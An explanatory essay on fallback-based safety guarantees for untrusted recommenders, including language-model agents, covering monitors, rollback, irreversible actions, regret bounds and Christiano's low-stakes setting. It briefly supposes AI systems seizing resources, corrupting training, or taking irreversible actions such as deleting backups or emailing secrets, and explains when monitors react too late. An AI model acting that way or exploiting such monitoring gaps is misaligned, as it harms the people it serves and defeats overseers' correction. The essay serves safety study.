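# Irreversible Actions and the Limits of Fallback-Based Safety Guarantees

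## What does a fallback guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A fallback guarantee is a proven limit on the harm or loss that a system can cause while it acts on unverified advice. The advice comes from an untrusted recommender, such as a neural network that flies an aircraft, a language model that runs commands on a company's computers, or a controller too complicated to check. Engineers build a wrapper around the recommender instead of proving anything about it. The wrapper has a monitor that checks the recommender's proposals or their effects, a trusted fallback, and a rule for switching between the recommender and the fallback. If the wrapper works, the loss stays under the limit no matter how bad the recommender is.

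A fallback guarantee assumes that the damage can still be corrected when the fallback takes over. No fallback can undo a plane crash, a leaked secret or a deleted record, so a guarantee that doesn't address such harms covers less than its wording suggests.

A rescue in May 2016 shows all the parts working together. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. It makes no difference to the design that the untrusted recommender was a human being,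 because the wrapper passes commands through unaltered until safety requires something else and needs no information about how the recommender works inside.

The cockpit also had an alarm, which sounded "pull up" at about 8,000 feet, but the pilot could not hear it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states the general rule that runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition, and that an alarm alone is neither. Switching the recommender off does not always count as a fallback either. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed.

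Other fields build wrappers differently. The F-16 system has a backup controller, an approach that goes back to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified controller with a verified one. Researchers in online algorithms use a rule to limit how far they follow machine-learned advice. AI developers retrain a model on the errors they observe in use, which is reasonable if the outcome doesn't depend heavily on a few decisions. People can override a system. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users interrupted the company's coding agent in about 9% of turns, and new users in 5%. Software can also roll back its own changes. STRATUS, one of the systems that *POLAR* (2026) reviews, splits its work into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of executed actions for an undo agent to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found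 a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on language-model agents, and mechanisms that undo effects outside the agent were even rarer.

### The promise

Ski rental, a standard problem in online algorithms, gives a numerical example of a fallback guarantee. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how long the season will last. The skier has a forecast, but it may be completely wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule under which the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and otherwise waits until day 200. If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 50, the skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for skis, when renting throughout would have cost 50. If the forecast is short but the season runs past day 200, the skier pays 299, when buying at the start would have cost 100. The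 skier never pays more than three times the best possible cost, however bad the forecast, and pays at most one and a half times that cost if the forecast is perfect.

The skier cannot return the skis, so the purchase is irreversible. The guarantee still holds because the purchase costs 100 and never more.

For systems that act in the physical world the limit is often a probability. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study a gate that admits or rejects proposals and hands control to a certified fallback after a rejection. Over T steps, they prove, the chance of a safety violation is at most

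α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α at each step limits the chance that the gate's list of permitted actions contains a bad one, and η is the chance that the engineers' advance analysis of the fallback fails. With 1,000 steps, an α of 0.00001 and an η of 0.001, the limit is 1.1%. The recommender appears nowhere in the sum. Someone could replace it with an adversary halfway through the run and the limit would be the same.

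"However bad" is a demanding standard, and a gate can fail to meet it even if the recommender isn't hostile. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. If its errors are independent, a recommender that submits ten bad proposals will get at least one through 40% of the time, and one that submits fifty will do so 92% of the time. Modern planners routinely retry, so Wan and colleagues require the gate to fix its whole list of permitted actions without relying on what the recommender submits. They also assume that the recommender has no other way to reach the controls.

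### Three conditions

What the proofs take for granted comes down to three things.

The state must still be recoverable, meaning that the fallback can reach an acceptable outcome from it. Under Wan and colleagues' definition, a permitted action must leave the fallback feasible. A system can lose recoverability well before anything visibly goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything or broken any rule but can no longer brake in time. Which states are recoverable also depends on the fallback. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), any fallback will support a guarantee as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed, but a weak one forces the wrapper to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states.

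The loss before correction must also have a limit, and that limit must be tolerable. This condition is easy to miss because it is often implicit in the units used to measure loss. For example, a standard theorem in Zhao and colleagues' survey, on choosing among several predictors, assumes losses between 0 and 1. A reader who applies it to payments or surgery has to work out how large a real loss 1 represents.

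The monitor also has to receive a signal of the error early enough for the fallback to act. Zhao and colleagues write that safety mechanisms work only while their signal is available and the action remains reversible. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly ties safe intervention to reachable states, backup control and switching deadlines.

### A toy case

Suppose a system runs for 10,000 steps, where each bad step adds 1 to the loss and good steps add nothing. The recommender proposes only bad steps from the start. After five steps, the monitor detects the problem and the wrapper switches to the fallback, which makes only good steps. The total loss is 5. In general, the loss is about the single-step stakes (the most loss one decision can cause) times the correction delay (the time until a correction takes effect), plus any loss from the switch itself.

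Nobody gets the 5 back. The guarantee never required that. It required the other 9,995 steps to go well.

If the first bad step cannot be undone, it jams the system, and every step adds 1 to the loss whoever is in control. The monitor still reports after five steps and the fallback still takes over, but the loss is 10,000. Detecting the bad step instantly would not have helped. A state from which no later behaviour can regain an acceptable outcome is called a trap, and the loss in it depends on the length of the run.

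With the undo restored, if one of the five bad steps loses 1,000 and the other four lose 1 each, the total loss is 1,004. A faster monitor helps little, because even one that reports after a single step may let the step with the larger loss through. Only a check before the action would stop it. The loss still has a formal limit, but that limit doesn't help someone who had 500 to lose.

If each bad step again adds 1 to the loss but the monitor needs 500 steps to trigger the fallback, the total loss is 500. A slow monitor does more damage when the other conditions may not hold, because the recommender has 500 steps in which to reach a trap or a high-loss step, instead of five. If each of those 500 steps adds 1,000, the total loss is 500,000.

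The original figure of 5 also covers only one episode. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched wrappers, in which the fallback keeps control until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe region. Each time the recommender regains control and fails again, the total rises by another 5, so twenty relapses add 100.

### States, actions, policies and regret

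Proofs about wrappers use a few common terms. The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. An action is what the system does in a state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, so the recommender and the fallback are both policies. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

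Pandya and colleagues apply this to a shopping assistant. The user's bank balance is part of the state, and a purchase is an action that lowers it. Failure is a balance below the user's monthly cost of living, regardless of how the model words its output. The process is partially observable because the assistant reads only the text of web pages and never sees the full state.

Regret is the learner's total loss over a whole run minus the loss that a comparison policy would have had. In the toy case, the fallback alone would have lost nothing, so the regret is 5, or 0.0005 per step, and the per-step figure shrinks as the run gets longer. In the jammed run, the regret is 1 per step forever. But if the comparison starts from the jammed state, the fallback also loses 1 per step, so the regret is zero.

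### Irreversible, unrecoverable, costly, catastrophic

A fallback guarantee has to distinguish four terms that people use almost interchangeably: irreversible, unrecoverable, costly to reverse, and catastrophic. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state afterwards. In classical planning, as *POLAR* summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions can cancel it. An outcome is unrecoverable if no acceptable result can be reached any more. The theory of learning in general environments keeps these two ideas separate. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) defines recoverability by what an agent can still gain if it behaves badly for a while and then switches to the best policy, and contrasts this with ergodicity, which requires a return to a starting state. An action is costly to reverse if the earlier state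 can be restored, but only by spending money or time. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) treats the ability to recover fast as a stronger condition than the ability to recover. A loss is catastrophic if it is very large, whether or not it can be undone.

An agent that manages a company's files can run into all four.

| What the agent does | Can the earlier state come back? | Can the company still do well? |
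|---|---|---|
| Moves a file | Yes, in a second | Almost always |
| Deletes a file that has a backup | Yes, apart from changes since the backup | Almost always |
| Deletes the backup too | No | Yes for an old canteen menu, perhaps not for the only customer database |
| Emails a document to a customer | No, once the customer has read it | Usually, with an apology; not if it contained the company's trade secrets |

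Backups make the second row look easier than it is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing a change can cause new damage, as when restoring yesterday's copy erases a paragraph a colleague added this morning. *Task-State Governance* (2026) addresses this kind of false reassurance with a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot reverse.

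Researchers disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, and reserves "irreversible" for cases such as deleting unique data that has no backup. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most severe class even if someone can delete the stored message, and Anthropic likewise gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues are asking whether the result is acceptable, which is close to recoverability, while the others are asking whether the earlier state can be restored. The first question is the one that matters for a fallback guarantee, although a cautious designer might well use irreversibility as a warning sign because it is easier to check.

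Irreversibility is a rough sign of how much is at stake, since most emails to customers do no harm, and neither does losing a canteen menu. Anthropic estimated, using its own model as the classifier, that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, but we can infer little from that percentage about how much was at stake.

Treating an irreversible action as reversible is the worse error. Suppose that an agent, while tidying up files, moves the company's bid for its largest contract out of the submissions folder an hour before the deadline. An employee moves the file back intact the next morning, but the contract has gone to a competitor, and by spring the company cannot pay its staff. The move was never reversible, because the full state included the clock and the client's decision as well as the folder. But a monitor with access only to the file system will log the move as a reversible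 action that was successfully reversed.

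## Why does a long-run guarantee fail when a mistake cannot be undone?

Many fallback guarantees limit the total loss over a long run. This leaves room for an algorithm to make mistakes and learn from them, because a loss of fixed size matters less per step as the run gets longer. But the loss from a trap, which the algorithm can't escape, grows with the run, so a longer run doesn't make it smaller per step.

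The proofs therefore require that every mistake can be undone. They usually express this requirement as a single number, the diameter, which is the largest cost or time needed to get from any state to any other.

### The price of changing one's mind

Borodin, Linial and Saks studied metrical task systems in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System* (1992). Such a system has a set of states with a distance between any two of them. Tasks arrive one at a time, and each has a cost in every state. The algorithm sees the current task but no later ones, then either stays in its current state or moves to another. The cost of the step is the task's cost in the chosen state, plus the distance if the algorithm moved. The states could be the possible contents of a computer's fast memory, the positions of service vehicles or the settings of a production machine.

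An algorithm's cost is usually compared with the cost that someone who knew every task in advance would incur. The algorithm is α-competitive if its expected cost is at most α times that cost, plus a constant that does not depend on the tasks. The diameter enters the bound through this constant.

Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, add an untrusted recommender that proposes a state at each step. They want the combined algorithm to be consistent, meaning close to optimal if the predictions are perfect, and robust, meaning about as good as the best algorithm without predictions if they are poor. (In the ski-rental example, the consistency was one and a half and the robustness was three.) They prove that the cost stays below

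(1 + ε) · min{α, 1 + 4η/OFF} · OFF + O(D/ε)

OFF is the cost of an offline algorithm, which knows all the tasks in advance. The prediction error η is the distance between the predicted state and the offline algorithm's state, summed over the run. The fallback, which ignores the predictions, is α-competitive. D is the diameter, the largest distance between any two states. The designer picks ε, which can be at most 1/4, and the O hides a constant factor.

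Suppose that OFF is 10,000, α is 5 and ε is 0.1. If the total prediction error is 500, the minimum is 1.2 and the main part of the limit is 13,200. If the error is 50,000, following the predictions could lead to a total of 21 times OFF, but the minimum is the fallback's 5, so the main part of the limit is 55,000. It stays there however much worse the predictions get. If D is 10 and the hidden constant is 1, the last term adds only 100. If D is a million, it adds ten million, which is far more than the rest of the limit.

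The algorithm simulates two versions of itself, one that follows the predictions and one that uses the fallback. A method by Blum and Burch gives each a probability, shifts probability towards the one doing better, and sometimes moves the algorithm from one version's state to the other's. Each such move has a cost of at most D, which is why D appears in the guarantee.

The 4η in the formula also depends on being able to return to a state after leaving it. The proof turns the offline algorithm's path into the prediction-follower's path one step at a time, and each change is a detour to another state and back. *Mixing predictions for online metric algorithms* (2023) uses a similar detour to limit the cost of any single step to 2D. The algorithm moves to a state where the task costs nothing, serves the task there and returns.

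In a metric, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. An agent can delete a customer database in a second, but nobody can restore it without a backup, so no metric describes both directions. If a modeller enters one second for each, the theorem is correct, but only for a world where the deletion is reversible. If the modeller enters infinity instead, D is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

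An algorithm can still have a guaranteed competitive ratio when the distance between two states differs by direction, as long as both distances are finite. Borodin and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio is 2n − 1 for n states with symmetric distances, and at most on the order of n² for any task system with finite distances. With one-way moves, there is no such ratio. Suppose that the starting state becomes unusable and the algorithm must make a one-way move to one of two other states, each at a cost of 1. Every later task then costs 1 in the state it chose and nothing in the other. Someone who knew the tasks in advance would have a total cost of 1, while the algorithm's total cost is 1 plus the number of later tasks.

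Some guarantees contain no D, which can make them look safer than they are. Antoniadis and colleagues also give a deterministic algorithm with a cost of at most 9 · min{α, 1 + 4η/OFF} · OFF and no additive term. *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (2026) explains how D can drop out. Two algorithms that start in the same state are never further apart than the total distance they have travelled, so the cost of switching is at most the cost they have already incurred. But switching may require retracing a path to the start, so the argument again requires that moves cost the same in both directions. In other results D is present but hidden. Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, prove a regret of order OPT^(2/3), where OPT is the cost of the best available heuristic. According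 to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, this form of the result treats the diameter D as a constant.

### The diameter in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, so the model can represent actions that cannot be undone. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines the diameter D of a Markov decision process as the largest average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each ordered pair. D is therefore infinite if even one state has no exit.

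Their algorithm, UCRL2, starts with no knowledge except which states and actions exist. It keeps all the models of the world that fit its observations, chooses the one with the highest achievable reward, and acts as if that model were true. If the model was too optimistic, the results rule it out. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

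34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

This grows more slowly than T, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero. D appears because a learner that tries a bad action may land in a bad part of the world and need up to D steps to get out, losing at most 1 on each. The proof uses the same idea to limit how much better one state can be than another, because the learner can always travel from the worse state to the better one, missing about D rewards on the way.

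Even without traps, the formula can take a very long time to become informative. With 10 states, 2 actions, a D of 10 and a δ of 1%, it falls below the trivial limit of 1 per step only after about 570 million steps. With a D of 1,000, it takes about 8 trillion steps. Real learners usually do much better than worst-case formulas, but no algorithm can remove the dependence on D. Jaksch and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is some process with diameter D on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that D and T are large enough.

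### A fallback that erases mistakes

Using a trusted policy at every step may not remove the need to be able to recover from mistakes. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) presents PROP, a wrapper that uses such a policy as a fallback in decision processes whose costs and dynamics can change over time. At each step, the fallback and the recommender both propose an action, and PROP takes the action closest to the recommender's within a ball around the fallback's.

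In the simpler version, the radius is a fixed fraction λ of the distance between the two proposals. Performance is measured by the ratio of PROP's expected cost to the best possible expected cost. This ratio is 1 plus a term proportional to (1 − λ)γ when the advice is perfect, where γ is the size of the action space, and the fallback's own worst ratio plus a term proportional to λγ when the advice is arbitrarily bad. In the more elaborate version, the recommender also supplies its estimates of future costs, and PROP reduces the radius when those estimates are inconsistent. The ratio is then 1 with perfect advice, and with bad advice its excess over the fallback's ratio approaches zero as the run gets longer.

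In the simpler result, the theorem limits the damage even when λ is 1 and PROP does whatever the recommender proposes. This is possible only in a world where no advice is catastrophic, which is what the assumptions describe. Costs must change at most in proportion to changes in the state and action. The fallback must also bring different states together over time. If it starts from two different states, the distance between them after k steps must be at most s(k) times the original distance, and the sum s(0) + s(1) + s(2) + … must stay below a constant.

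Suppose an untrusted controller lets a vaccine store warm up by 4 degrees, and the fallback then halves the excess every hour. The excess adds up to 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 degree-hours however long the run, which satisfies the condition. But if the warming spoils the vaccines, the difference between the spoiled store and an unspoiled one never shrinks, so the sum keeps growing with the length of the run. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on whether the modeller counted the vaccines as part of the state. Li and colleagues show that model predictive control, a standard method that replans at every step, has the required property in some linear systems. Someone would have to argue case by case that the property holds for a company's files or a patient's health.

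### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two rooms it can never leave. In one it will always receive the highest reward, and in the other it will always receive the lowest. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Poland and Hutter (2005) describe an older version in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, in which the agent stays in heaven while it prays and goes to hell for good if it curses once.

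No learner can solve this by trial and error. Take two worlds that differ only in which door leads to Heaven. Before its first move the learner has the same information in both, so it picks the left door with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left and pT if Heaven is on the right. These add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is T/2 or more. The learner finds out which world it is in after one step, but by then it cannot switch doors. If a 1,000-step road led from Hell to Heaven, a wrong choice would add only about 1,000 to its regret, however large T was.

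A trusted fallback changes the problem without solving it. Suppose the fallback loses 0.5 per step, and the recommender proposes a one-way move to a state where the loss per step is either 0 forever or 1 forever. If the wrapper accepts with probability q, its expected loss per step is (1 − q)/2 in the good case and (1 + q)/2 in the bad one, so it gains q/2 over the fallback in the first case and loses the same amount in the second. A wrapper that never accepts keeps the fallback's guarantee but gets no benefit from the recommender on such moves, however good the recommender is. Consistency and robustness, which Antoniadis and colleagues could combine with a modest sacrifice, conflict directly here.

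Any positive result has to break the symmetry between the two worlds. In Plaut and colleagues' classification, some researchers assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the system periodically. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of dangerous actions or a policy known to be safe, and a few let it ask a mentor. The first assumption is by far the most common, though it suits a video game, which can be reset without harm, much better than a hospital.

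### How a trapped agent can have no regret

One can also "solve" Heaven or Hell by changing the definition of regret. The comparison policy can either follow its own path from the beginning or start from the learner's current position. With the second choice, regret in Hell is zero, as in the jammed run of the toy case, because every policy does equally badly there. Plaut and colleagues note that by this standard an agent in Hell counts as successful.

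Researchers use the path-dependent definition because nobody can observe what would have happened on a different path, and because the two definitions agree in prediction problems, where the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Jaksch and colleagues compare UCRL2 with the optimal policy on that policy's own path, and mention other work that uses the learner's path. They point out that, in an extreme case, a learner that maximizes only its next reward can have zero regret by the path-dependent measure without ever reaching the states with the best rewards. Readers of a safety argument that claims "no regret" therefore need to know which comparison it refers to.

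Poland and Hutter tried to make the two definitions agree in as many situations as possible. They study a master algorithm that chooses among experts whose advice changes the environment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. If the opponent cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move, steady cooperation is best in the long run, but a standard expert algorithm learns to defect because it compares losses one round at a time. Poland and Hutter therefore let each chosen expert stay in control for longer and longer periods, so that its effect on the opponent has time to show. They prove that the average loss approaches that of the best expert on the path taken, and that the result is optimal if some strategy can reach an ideal course of events within a fixed number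 of steps.

The algorithm can fail even when escape is always possible, if escaping takes longer as time passes. In one variant of heaven and hell, an agent that is in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying for t steps in a row. But the algorithm keeps trying experts at random, with probability n^(−1/4) at its n-th choice. At the millionth choice, that probability is still about 3%, while escape takes more than a million uninterrupted prayers. The algorithm almost surely ends up in hell permanently.

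This matters for any wrapper that gives a rejected recommender another chance. With that exploration rate and two experts, the algorithm makes about 42,000 random trials in its first million choices, half of them with the worse expert. If each trial of the worse expert had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a trap, the algorithm would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding the trap. Poland and Hutter themselves call the algorithm too defensive and think such exploration is acceptable only if all the experts are good to begin with.

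### Recovering the reward, not the state

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, defines two kinds of environment that let an agent recover from mistakes. An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still attain the best long-run average reward. (Strictly, this is the upper limit of the average, because the average may never converge.) An environment is value-stable if the agent can also recover quickly.

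They explain "fast" by comparing two people. A takes k actions, possibly all bad, and then learns how the world works. B acted optimally from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if A can from then on earn as much as B except for a loss d that grows more slowly than k. Formally, for every history of k steps there must be a policy for A such that

P(B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

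where both rewards cover the n steps after step k, ε is any small positive number, and the φ values have a finite sum over all n. If d is √k, then 10,000 bad steps lead to a further loss of 100, or 1% of k, and a million bad steps to a loss of 1,000, or 0.1%.

Neither definition requires the agent to return to an earlier state. Ryabko and Hutter consider that requirement unnecessarily strong, since the agent only needs to be able to earn high rewards again. They also want to cover environments where the agent never observes a state or where the distant past continues to affect what happens. For example, a company that keeps a permanent log of every transaction never returns to an earlier state, but it can recover from a bad order. However, this standard only accounts for harm that the reward measures. If the reward leaves out harm to customers whose data leaked, the environment counts as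 recoverable after the leak.

What a learner can achieve depends on which definition its environments meet. For any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy attains the best long-run average in every one of them. If the environments are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that a policy exists whose average repeatedly comes as close as desired to the best value, but may fall away in between. For example, suppose the bottom rung of a ladder pays 1 per step and the other rungs pay nothing. If the agent can only climb down one rung at a time, returning after climbing n rungs takes n steps, so the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. If one action takes the agent straight to the bottom, the environment is value-stable.

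Slow recovery defeats learning because each experiment loses too much reward. Suppose that action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives nothing in one possible world. In the other worlds it gives 2, but only after the agent has taken a some unknown minimum number of times and then taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. An agent that has taken a 1,000 times needs 1,001 b's in a row to test whether b gives 2, and a failed test leaves its average reward below one half. If it repeats such tests forever, its average keeps falling below one half in the world where b always gives nothing. If it stops testing, it may miss the higher reward in another world. Ryabko and Hutter use this example to prove that no policy does well in all of these worlds, even though every mistake in them is recoverable.

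A weaker target for environments with real traps is the worst-case optimal value, which is the average reward an agent can still attain after the worst possible history. Under conditions similar to value-stability, a single policy attains at least this value in every environment of a countable collection. In Heaven or Hell, the worst-case value is the reward in Hell, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

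### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee. It requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible from its current situation, whatever mistakes it made earlier. An agent in a trap already meets this standard. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this requirement is dangerous if the agent has to satisfy it in every computable environment.

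Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the loss of that ability incapacitation, because an autopilot that cannot crash an aircraft presumably cannot fly it either.

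The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. Suppose the agent only ever carries out some plan nine times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the plan's tenth trial, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent has no evidence against this environment. If it never makes the tenth trial, it falls short of the optimum there forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to every later trial. If one plan destroys the agent with a probability of at least 0.1% each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 trials is at most about 0.005%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

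The theorem is limited as a warning about real systems. It covers an infinite future and gives no date, so an engineer cannot use it to derive a failure rate for the next ten years. An event can also become inaccessible for a harmless reason, such as someone removing the danger. And the theorem applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as a real possibility, including ones that suddenly become extremely good on the tenth trial of a pointless plan, and few engineers would want such an agent. The narrower practical lesson is that a designer who promises that a system will eventually find the best behaviour in any world also promises that it will keep experimenting, regardless of what the experiments can destroy.

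An agent can avoid this problem by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point to Bayesian agents, which weigh the likely benefit of each experiment against what they might lose by it and may stop exploring. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on, and the agent starts with even odds that the time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward has risen to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore takes the safe action from then on, even if the other action starts giving rewards at step 102.

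## How much can one step cost, and how late can its effects appear?

Even in a world without traps, a fallback guarantee can fail because one mistake does too much harm or because its effects appear too late. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano combined both limits in one formula. To separate the problem of scoring an AI system's decisions correctly from that of preventing rare disasters, he defined a "low-stakes" setting in which only the scoring problem remains.

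### Low stakes

A setting is low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much. The outcome depends only on the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The condition applies to all the world's AI systems together. If they start to seize resources or corrupt the training process, retraining must change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

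Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, restate Christiano's formal target. Over T decisions, the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned system's by at most

O(ρk√T)

Here k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and ρ is the most that one decision can add to the total loss if every later decision is good. ρ therefore includes the decision's later effects. In the toy case where one bad step jammed the system for 10,000 steps, that step added 10,000 to the total loss, although it added only 1 when it happened.

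To see why retraining is enough, suppose the developers can score every decision perfectly. We can turn a run in which all decisions are good into the actual run by replacing each good decision with the system's actual one, starting from the beginning. Each replacement lowers the total by at most ρ, and the regret is the sum of these T small reductions. Online learning methods can keep this sum low. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each scored decision, has regret of order ρ√T when k is 1 and the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). Nobody has to foresee how the inputs will change, because the system does badly for a while after each change and then adapts.

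The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar limit to hold, since whatever stops training from finding the best model would also hold back the aligned model used for comparison. This argument is plausible but unproven.

Suppose that everything at stake is worth 1, T is 10,000, k is 100 and the hidden constant is 1. If one decision can lose at most 0.000001, the limit is 0.000001 × 100 × 100 = 0.01, or 1% of the value. If one decision can lose 0.01, the limit is 100, which is 100 times the value at stake, so the formula provides no useful guarantee. Even if k were 1, the limit would be 1, the entire value at stake.

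Retraining does not explain the good result in the first case. Ten thousand decisions with a loss of 0.000001 each add up to 0.01 even if nobody retrains the system. The formula gives a smaller total than this simple sum only when T is larger than k². Over a million decisions, for example, the simple sum is 1 and the formula gives 0.1.

k is also easy to underestimate because it counts decisions, not days. If copies of a model make a million decisions an hour and the developer retrains it once a week, k is 168 million. Even with a ρ of 0.000001, the total cost of those decisions could reach 168 before the first correction.

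If imperfect scores leave a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong even after successful training, Buhl and colleagues give the limit as O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term grows in proportion to T, so unlike the first, it doesn't shrink per step as the run gets longer. With a ρ of 0.000001, a k of 100 and an ε′ of 1%, both terms reach 1 after 100 million decisions. Beyond that, the second term, which comes from the errors that remain after training, is the larger one.

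Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the scores exactly, because the right decision may depend on facts that only emerge years later. The formula's k covers the time that retraining takes once the data are in, but not the wait until an error shows up in the data. If an agent writes 10,000 contracts a month, all with the same flawed clause, and the first lawsuit comes after two years, the agent will have written 240,000 flawed contracts by then, even if the developer retrained it every month. Penalties on side effects have the same problem when the effects appear after the task is over.

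### When one error ends everything

An error rate of 1% sounds low. If each error costs 1 and the costs add up, a system loses about 100 over 10,000 steps and achieves 99% of the possible total. But if any error ends the run, the system has to get through all the steps without one, and the probability of that is

0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−44

or 2 in 10^44. On average the run ends after 100 steps. For a 99% chance of survival, the error rate would have to be about one in a million.

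The average is a good guide when payoffs add up, but it can be a very poor one when they multiply, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. It can mislead even when no factor is zero. Suppose each step multiplies an investor's wealth by 1.6 or 0.5, with equal odds. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount. But a typical investor has 50 gains and 50 losses, and ends up with about 0.0014% of the starting amount. A few extremely lucky investors account for the high average.

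Logarithms turn products into sums, so a designer could apply Christiano's formula to the logarithm of wealth. Losing half the wealth lowers its logarithm by 0.69, and losing all of it lowers the logarithm by an infinite amount. If any decision can lose everything, ρ is infinite and the formula sets no limit.

Christiano's definition therefore treats ruin correctly, as long as someone estimates ρ. A test score that counts all errors alike gives no information about ρ, because a system that misspells names and one that occasionally wires the company's savings to the wrong account can both have a 1% error rate.

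### The race between correction and harm

Harm often builds up for a while before it becomes irreversible, and the wrapper has that long to act. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this as a race. Their agent normally operates at some distance from a limit, such as a cap on borrowing. At some unknown moment, perhaps because of a malicious instruction, it starts to drift towards the limit. Monitors take noisy readings at regular intervals, and a controller stops the drift once they are confident enough that something is wrong. The condition for winning the race is

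average detection time + reaction time < escape time

where the escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift.

In the trading example, the monitors take a reading every 0.1 seconds and need about 35 readings, so detection takes 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05. The drift takes 20 seconds to reach the limit, so the controller acts with more than 16 seconds to spare. If the monitors take a reading only every 30 seconds, 35 readings take more than 17 minutes. To satisfy the inequality, the interval between readings can be at most about 0.57 seconds. A car with brakes that respond late has the same timing problem, as did the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when its losses grew faster than its staff could find the fault.

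Satisfying the inequality narrowly isn't enough, because the agent's position also fluctuates at random. Suppose the distance to the limit is 2, as in the trading example, and the random movement over one second is typically about 0.2. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives about a 0.001% chance of a breach if detection and reaction together take 3.55 seconds. If they take 19 seconds, the inequality still holds, but the chance is about 54%.

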